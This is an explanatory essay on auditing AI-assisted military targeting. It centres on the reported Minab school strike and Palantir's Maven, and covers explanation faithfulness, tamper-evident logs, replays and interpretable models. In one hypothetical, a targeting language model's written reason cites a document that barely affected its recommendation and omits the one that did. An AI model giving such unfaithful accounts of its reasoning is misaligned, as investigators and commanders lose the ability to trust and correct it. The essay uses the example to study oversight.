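Researchers can use the acceptance rate, which is how often people accept a system's advice, to tell whether people use a display and whether they treat a machine differently from a human colleague. If they calculate the rate separately for right and wrong advice, they can also tell whether the display helps people catch errors. A buyer should therefore ask for both rates, measured with people who do the job, working under realistic time limits.

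Neither rate measures faithfulness, because a faithful explanation can lower acceptance of correct labels and an unfaithful one can improve decisions. For example, an analyst might reject a correct "launcher" label after a map accurately shows that the classifier relied on the gravel under the launcher. In another image, a map might highlight a tube that the classifier did not rely on, leading the analyst to look closely, recognise a drainpipe and reject the wrong label.

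To find out whether readers learn anything about the computation, researchers would have to ask them about it. They could train a classifier to rely on gravel and confirm that it does by swapping the ground in test images. They could then show half of a group of analysts a map that correctly highlights the gravel and the other half a map that highlights the tube, and ask each analyst whether the label would change if the same vehicle stood on asphalt. Researchers could check the answers by running the classifier on the altered image, so the scoring would not depend on which map the analysts found more convincing.

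## What must a log contain for an investigator to check its explanations?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Bloomberg investigated the strike with help from officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that these officials described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much trust in the Maven Smart System. The first two came before Maven produced any output, so explaining how Maven reached its output would not have corrected them.

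### The school in Minab

American databases had listed the compound for years as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, walls and separate entrances seem to have cut the school off from the neighbouring base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database for targeting. The people who planned the strike never received those notes.

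Staff loaded the outdated entry into Maven with other candidates, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and the team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site before the launch.

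Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. This suggests that software could have done some of the checking that users wrongly thought Maven was doing, though it doesn't make Palantir responsible for the strike.

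The Pentagon has not published its findings. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that the inquiry had been with a military command for months while leaders delayed ordering a standard intelligence review. By September the full report was nearly complete, according to Bloomberg's sources. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November elections. It was still unreleased on 26 November, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

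No public account of the strike seems to mention a confidence score, a heat map or a written reason from Maven, so it is unknown whether Maven computed a score for the school, or whether anyone could find it now. An analysis relayed by Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* blames old data and a very fast targeting process, not a language model.

Reports also differ on what happened to the warnings. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) refers to reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, but Bloomberg's sources said the 2019 notes never reached the planners. Both could be true if there was more than one warning. A record of what each person had on screen, and when, could help resolve the difference.

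### A faithful explanation of a wrong record

Suppose a very simple program ranks sites with the formula

$$s = 0.1 + 0.6\,m + 0.2\,b - 0.7\,c,$$

where $m$ is 1 if a database lists the site as military, $b$ is 1 if it is next to a base, and $c$ is 1 if a report describes civilian use. (This program is invented and has nothing to do with how Maven works.) A former military building that now houses a school, with an outdated listing and no report of civilian use in the database, gets a score of 0.9.

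Attribution is easy here because the formula only adds things up. With a baseline of zero for every feature, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give the listing 0.6 and the nearby base 0.2. These scores are faithful to the formula, since removing the listing would lower the site's score by exactly 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3. But the listing is false, and an officer who reads "listed as a military facility: 0.6" sees what looks like a good reason to strike.

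The missing report gets an attribution score of 0 because $c$ is 0. The score would also be 0 if someone had searched every relevant system that morning and found no sign of civilian use. An attribution method divides the output among the inputs the program received, so it cannot assign any of it to a note in a database that the program never searched. If the program had received the 2019 note, $c$ would have been 1 and the site's score would have been 0.2.

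A log can show this gap by listing the databases the software searched, the date of each search, and the date of the evidence behind each entry. An entry such as "Listed as military, last confirmed from an image taken 11 years ago" gives an officer a reason to look again. Recording this information requires no knowledge of how the model works, and for an error like the one in Minab, it would probably have been more useful than any explanation of the model.

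### A record that someone can check

An investigator with only the four fields of the launcher entry could not repeat the computation. A checkable record would also contain the following:

| What to store | In the launcher entry | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input, source and date | The pixels the classifier received, and the original image | Run the same input again |
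| Model version | The weights and the software that ran them | Rule out a later update |
| Settings | The temperature for the scores; the prompt and random seed for the language model | Reproduce the score and the text |
| All outputs | Logits of 4.0, 1.5 and 0 | See which label came second |
| Documents and searches | Reports the system retrieved, with dates, and databases it searched | Remove a report, or look for a missing one |
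| Thresholds | 0.70, and who set it | See how close the case was |
| Attribution method and baseline | For example, occlusion of the launcher probability with a grey square, with the scores as numbers | Recompute the heat map |
| What the operator saw | The contents of the screen, with times and actions | Compare the output with the decision |

The log should contain the image as the classifier received it, not only the original, because software usually crops and resizes images first. If cropping cut off the driver's cab, a person looking at the original would not know that the classifier never received that part. The log should also store the heat map as numbers, because a coloured picture may omit the negative scores, and its brightest red may stand for a large effect in one image and a tiny one in the next.

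The last row matters because a person can approve an output without reviewing it. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If an officer had the launcher entry open for six seconds and never enlarged the image, the heat map probably did little to inform the decision. According to Just Security, a bill by Senator Adam Schiff on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons would require systems to distinguish human actions from machine actions. The same distinction would be useful in decision-support software, where a person can edit a machine's recommendation before passing it on.

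Storage should not be a serious obstacle. If each image takes 50 megabytes, 1,000 entries a day need 50 gigabytes. A classifier with 100 million four-byte weights takes 400 megabytes, and a force needs to store each version only once. The force should also keep at least a sample of detections that fell below the threshold.

Investigators also need to know that nobody has edited the log. Software can compute a hash of each entry, a short code that changes if anything in the entry changes, and include the previous entry's hash in the calculation:

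$$h_t = H(h_{t-1},\, e_t).$$

Here $e_t$ is the new entry, $H$ is the function that computes the code, and $h_{t-1}$ is the previous entry's code. Anyone who altered an old entry would have to recompute every later code, and comparing the latest code with a copy held by another office would reveal the change. This protects the record against tampering but does not show whether a recorded heat map is faithful to how the system reached its output.

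### Investigating the launcher entry

Suppose a force attacked the vehicle in the running example, and a site visit showed that the vehicle was a builder's lorry carrying a drainpipe. The investigators have the complete record. Their results below are hypothetical.

The investigators first replay the case by running the stored input through the stored model with the stored settings. The replay should give logits of 4.0, 1.5 and 0 and a score of 0.91. If it gave 0.78, something would be missing from the record, perhaps a later version of the weights or a different crop. They would have to find it before going further, because otherwise they would be testing a different computation from the one that preceded the attack. They then recompute the heat map and confirm that it is brightest over the tube.

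Next they edit the image. Editing can itself disturb a classifier, so as a control, they also cut out the vehicle and paste it back in the same place.

| Image | Score for "mobile launcher" |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.91 |
| Vehicle cut out and pasted back | 0.90 |
| Tube replaced with an empty lorry bed, five versions | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Vehicle replaced with more gravel | 0.20 |
| Same vehicle on asphalt, five versions | 0.22 to 0.31, average 0.27 |
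| Asphalt without a vehicle | 0.03 |

The tube, which the heat map highlighted, made almost no difference. The ground made a large one. Yet gravel alone was not enough either, since the score without the vehicle was only 0.20. The interaction between vehicle and ground, calculated as for the radar images, is

$$0.91 - 0.27 - 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.47,$$

so about half of the score depended on having a vehicle and gravel in the same image. The classifier seems to have learned something like "large vehicle on gravel".

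The implication for the heat map depends on how the software made it. If the log lists occlusion, measured by the change in launcher probability, the investigators would repeat the test with the logged grey square. If the probability dropped sharply with the grey square but barely changed with a realistic lorry bed, that would suggest the classifier had reacted to the square. If the log lists Grad-CAM, the mistake was to read the map as showing the effect of removing the tube. Without the name of the method, the investigators could not tell whether the map was faulty or had been misread.

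The investigators should still be careful with these results, because edited images have some of the same weaknesses as deletion tests, even with five versions and a control. Real photographs of known lorries and launchers on both kinds of ground would be stronger evidence. If the photographs confirmed the pattern, the investigators could search the log for every other object labelled "mobile launcher" on gravel and warn the people about to act on those labels.

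Now suppose the system also contained a language model, which received the label and two documents and recommended the vehicle as a target. One document was an informant's report of missile troops nearby. The other was an analyst's note from an earlier flight that had already called the vehicle a launcher. The written reason cited the informant. The investigators run each version 20 times:

| Documents given to the language model | Recommended as a target |
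|---|---|
| Both | 18 of 20 |
| Without the informant's report | 17 of 20 |
| Without the analyst's note | 5 of 20 |
| Without either | 4 of 20 |

The written reason cited the document that hardly mattered and left out the one that did. The difference between 18 and 17 could easily be chance. For shares of 0.90 and 0.85 in 20 runs each, the standard error of the difference, which is its typical size of random variation, is

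$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{20} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{20}} \approx 0.10,$$

twice the observed difference of 0.05. The effect of the note, 0.65, is more than five times its own standard error. The last row covers the case in which either document alone would have been enough, which removing one at a time would miss.

All this concerns the software, but the officer who approved the attack may have relied on the recommendation, the informant's report, or a phone call that no log recorded. The screen record narrows the possibilities, but the investigators would also have to interview the officer.

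### When a replay is impossible

A replay can differ from the original output even with the right model and input. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a machine kept only three significant digits, 1000 + 4 would round to 1000, and so would adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1000 + 8 would round to 1010. Real machines keep many more digits, but a neural network performs billions of additions, so small differences can accumulate. A classifier might give a score of 0.9104 instead of 0.9105, which matters only if a threshold falls between the two.

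Language models are more sensitive, because one different token can change everything the model writes after it. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off, and got 80 different texts. The texts differed because the order in which the server added numbers depended on how many other requests it was handling. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. A buyer can therefore ask for reproducible runs, although they may be slower. Without them, investigators can measure how often a model gives a particular recommendation, but they may never reproduce the text that the officer read.

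The model may also be unavailable by the time of an investigation, because vendors withdraw old versions and a military unit can retrain an image recogniser overnight, as the Americans did for Ukraine. After the Iran campaign, an investigator could struggle even to identify the right language model. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites reports that American forces used Maven with Anthropic's Claude. According to Just Security, a Pentagon official stated under oath that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to workflows in Maven during the same war. The Pentagon had also fallen out with Anthropic in February and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. Nine months later, an investigator would need to know which model had handled a given file and have a working copy of it. A force could require suppliers to deposit every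 version with a third party before it goes into use.

Contractors may object to that, since the weights are their main asset. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, warns that the military has difficulty inspecting proprietary targeting algorithms for biases that could lead to misidentified civilians. It also describes a battlefield communications system by Palantir and Anduril. The US Army called the system a "black box" in 2025 because nobody could tell whether unauthorised users had access to its applications and data. The army has apparently reduced the problem. An audit log in a system with that problem would be poor evidence unless someone kept independent copies of the log's hashes.

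Occlusion tests and replays with a report removed don't require access to the weights, but the force would need a contractual right to run the model. It would also need its own copy or a sealed one, because a contractor running the tests on its own servers could quietly use a corrected version.

Secrecy keeps outsiders from getting even this far. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) quotes The Intercept's conclusion that establishing AI's role in enough cases is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Classified logs could still help a military investigator, a court with cleared staff or a parliamentary committee, but families in Minab would depend on what those people chose to publish.

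### Rules that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that explaining opaque models is a mistake when the stakes are high. She points out that a post-hoc explanation cannot agree with the original model everywhere. If it did, it could replace the model. She recommends models whose decision rule people can read directly, so that the explanation is the computation itself.

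One of Rudin's example models predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. She believes that accuracy and readability often do not conflict, especially when the data's columns already have a clear meaning.

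The site-ranking formula above is a readable model in this sense. It would still have recommended the school, because the listing was wrong. But a reviewer could have seen before the war that no term in the formula depended on the listing's age, and could have added one. With an opaque model, the reviewer would have had to find this out by testing it with old and new records. Readable models therefore have a real advantage in systems that combine database fields.

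Satellite images are harder, because a single pixel means too little to use in a short rule. Rudin and her colleagues developed networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images and add up the similarities. Such a network could label the vehicle a launcher because its tube resembled the tube in a particular training photograph. Hoffmann and colleagues found in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) that a network could score two image parts as similar when they didn't look similar to a person, and that even ordinary image compression could lead to incomprehensible matches. An investigator can read how the similarities were added up, but a neural network still computes them.

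Readable rules can also make people worse at noticing errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see a simple formula were better at predicting what the model would do but less able to detect and correct its large mistakes, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them from what was unusual about the apartment. This is a weaker objection to using readable models in an inquiry than to displaying their formulas on a targeting screen, because an investigator may have weeks to study a rule while an analyst has seconds.

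The sensible course is to use readable models wherever they are accurate enough, and to demand evidence from any supplier who claims they aren't. A system could use a neural network to find vehicles and readable rules for every later step, such as checking that a record is recent enough and that a target has enough independent sources. Investigators would then need to run experiments only on the neural network.

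### Looking at the activations

For a neural network, investigators can also change the activations. The log does not have to store them, because investigators can recompute them from the input, the weights and the settings. In the launcher case, they could take activations from the version on asphalt and patch them into the original run, one group at a time, until the launcher score fell. This might show whether the classifier responded to the gravel's texture or its brightness, and so which other images were at risk.

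Coverage is still the main weakness, at least for language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They partly used a simplified replacement model, which does not always compute things the same way, so they had to confirm their findings by intervening in the original model.

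Activation analysis is too slow for 1,000 targets a day, but an inquiry into one strike has months. The harder problems are that intelligence files are long and that the method gave no satisfying account for three in four of the prompts it was tried on. For now, investigators can use it to supplement a replay by suggesting a cause, which they then test on the inputs. An armed force that relied on it alone would probably have no explanation in most cases.

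### How much explanation should a force require?

The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks explanation gets too much attention. In *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), he argues that it mainly helps the people who design and repair a system, and matters much less to those who use it in the field. A soldier needs to know when the system works and when it fails, and that knowledge comes from testing the system and training with it. Wood thinks how people and machines work together matters more, and he warns that an explainable system may seem less prone to mistakes than it is. In *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers argue that the law of armed conflict gives a force reasons to want both performance and explainability. But a force may have to give up some performance to get more explanation, and a less accurate system can kill more civilians.

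Human Rights Watch takes nearly the opposite position. It calls for an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states take several steps, including requiring all systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It argues that commanders cannot apply the law to a representation of a situation if they cannot test that representation. It also argues against relying on performance, because tests give only a partial picture of how AI systems fail, data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system for another, and engineers who cannot explain an output have trouble finding where a failure began.

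Numbers support part of that answer. Suppose testers want to be 95% sure that a system's error rate is below $p$, and the system makes no errors in $n$ independent trials. They need

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Supporting a claimed error rate of 1% or less takes about 300 trials without a mistake, and the result holds only for similar conditions. Snow, jungle and a new satellite would each require new trials. At the pace of the first day in Iran, a 1% error rate would still mean ten wrong targets a day. According to Just Security, a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would require evidence that systems for the use of force make no more errors than trained human operators. That standard is reasonable, but the evidence would apply only to the conditions tested.

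Outsiders are also losing the means to check performance. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the Pentagon had ended its public reports on weapons testing. Results from the field are hard to interpret. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. According to Airwars figures relayed by Bot Mutiny, there were 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in Somalia in the two years before Maven was introduced there, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. The minimum number of deaths per strike therefore rose from 0.39 to 0.52. But Donald Trump had declared part of the country an area of active hostilities shortly before Maven was introduced, so these figures cannot show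 what the software contributed.

Making explanation a condition of use could demand too much or too little, depending on what "explainable" means. If it means a complete and faithful account of why a large neural network gave an output, no current method can provide one, and the moratorium would be permanent for such models, which some people would welcome. If it means only that the screen has to include an explanation, a supplier could comply with a heat map that highlights a tube the classifier ignored. Human Rights Watch's own list of the sources of opacity is more useful. Besides technical opacity, it includes missing information about the data, interactions between components, commercial and military secrecy, and poor documentation, training or procedures. A force can reduce most of these without any progress in explaining neural networks.

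The Minab case partly supports both sides. A test of how well Maven recognises vehicles would not have caught an outdated listing, and a good score could have reassured the planners. Better user training might have helped, because users believed that Maven would flag old records, which is the kind of misunderstanding Wood has in mind. Traceability, meaning visible sources and dates, would have addressed the error most directly, and a faithful explanation of the model would have helped least.

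The two positions are also closer on investigations than on operations. Even on Wood's view, someone investigating a mistaken strike is a troubleshooter and needs more explanation than the officer who used the system. It would be reasonable to require that the operator's screen show tested performance and clear sources, and that the investigator be able to run a full replay and change the inputs, whether or not the operator sees a heat map.

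Meeting these requirements helps only if someone reads the log. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. Central Command's civilian-harm team has one person left, who would need about 25 working weeks to spend an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets.
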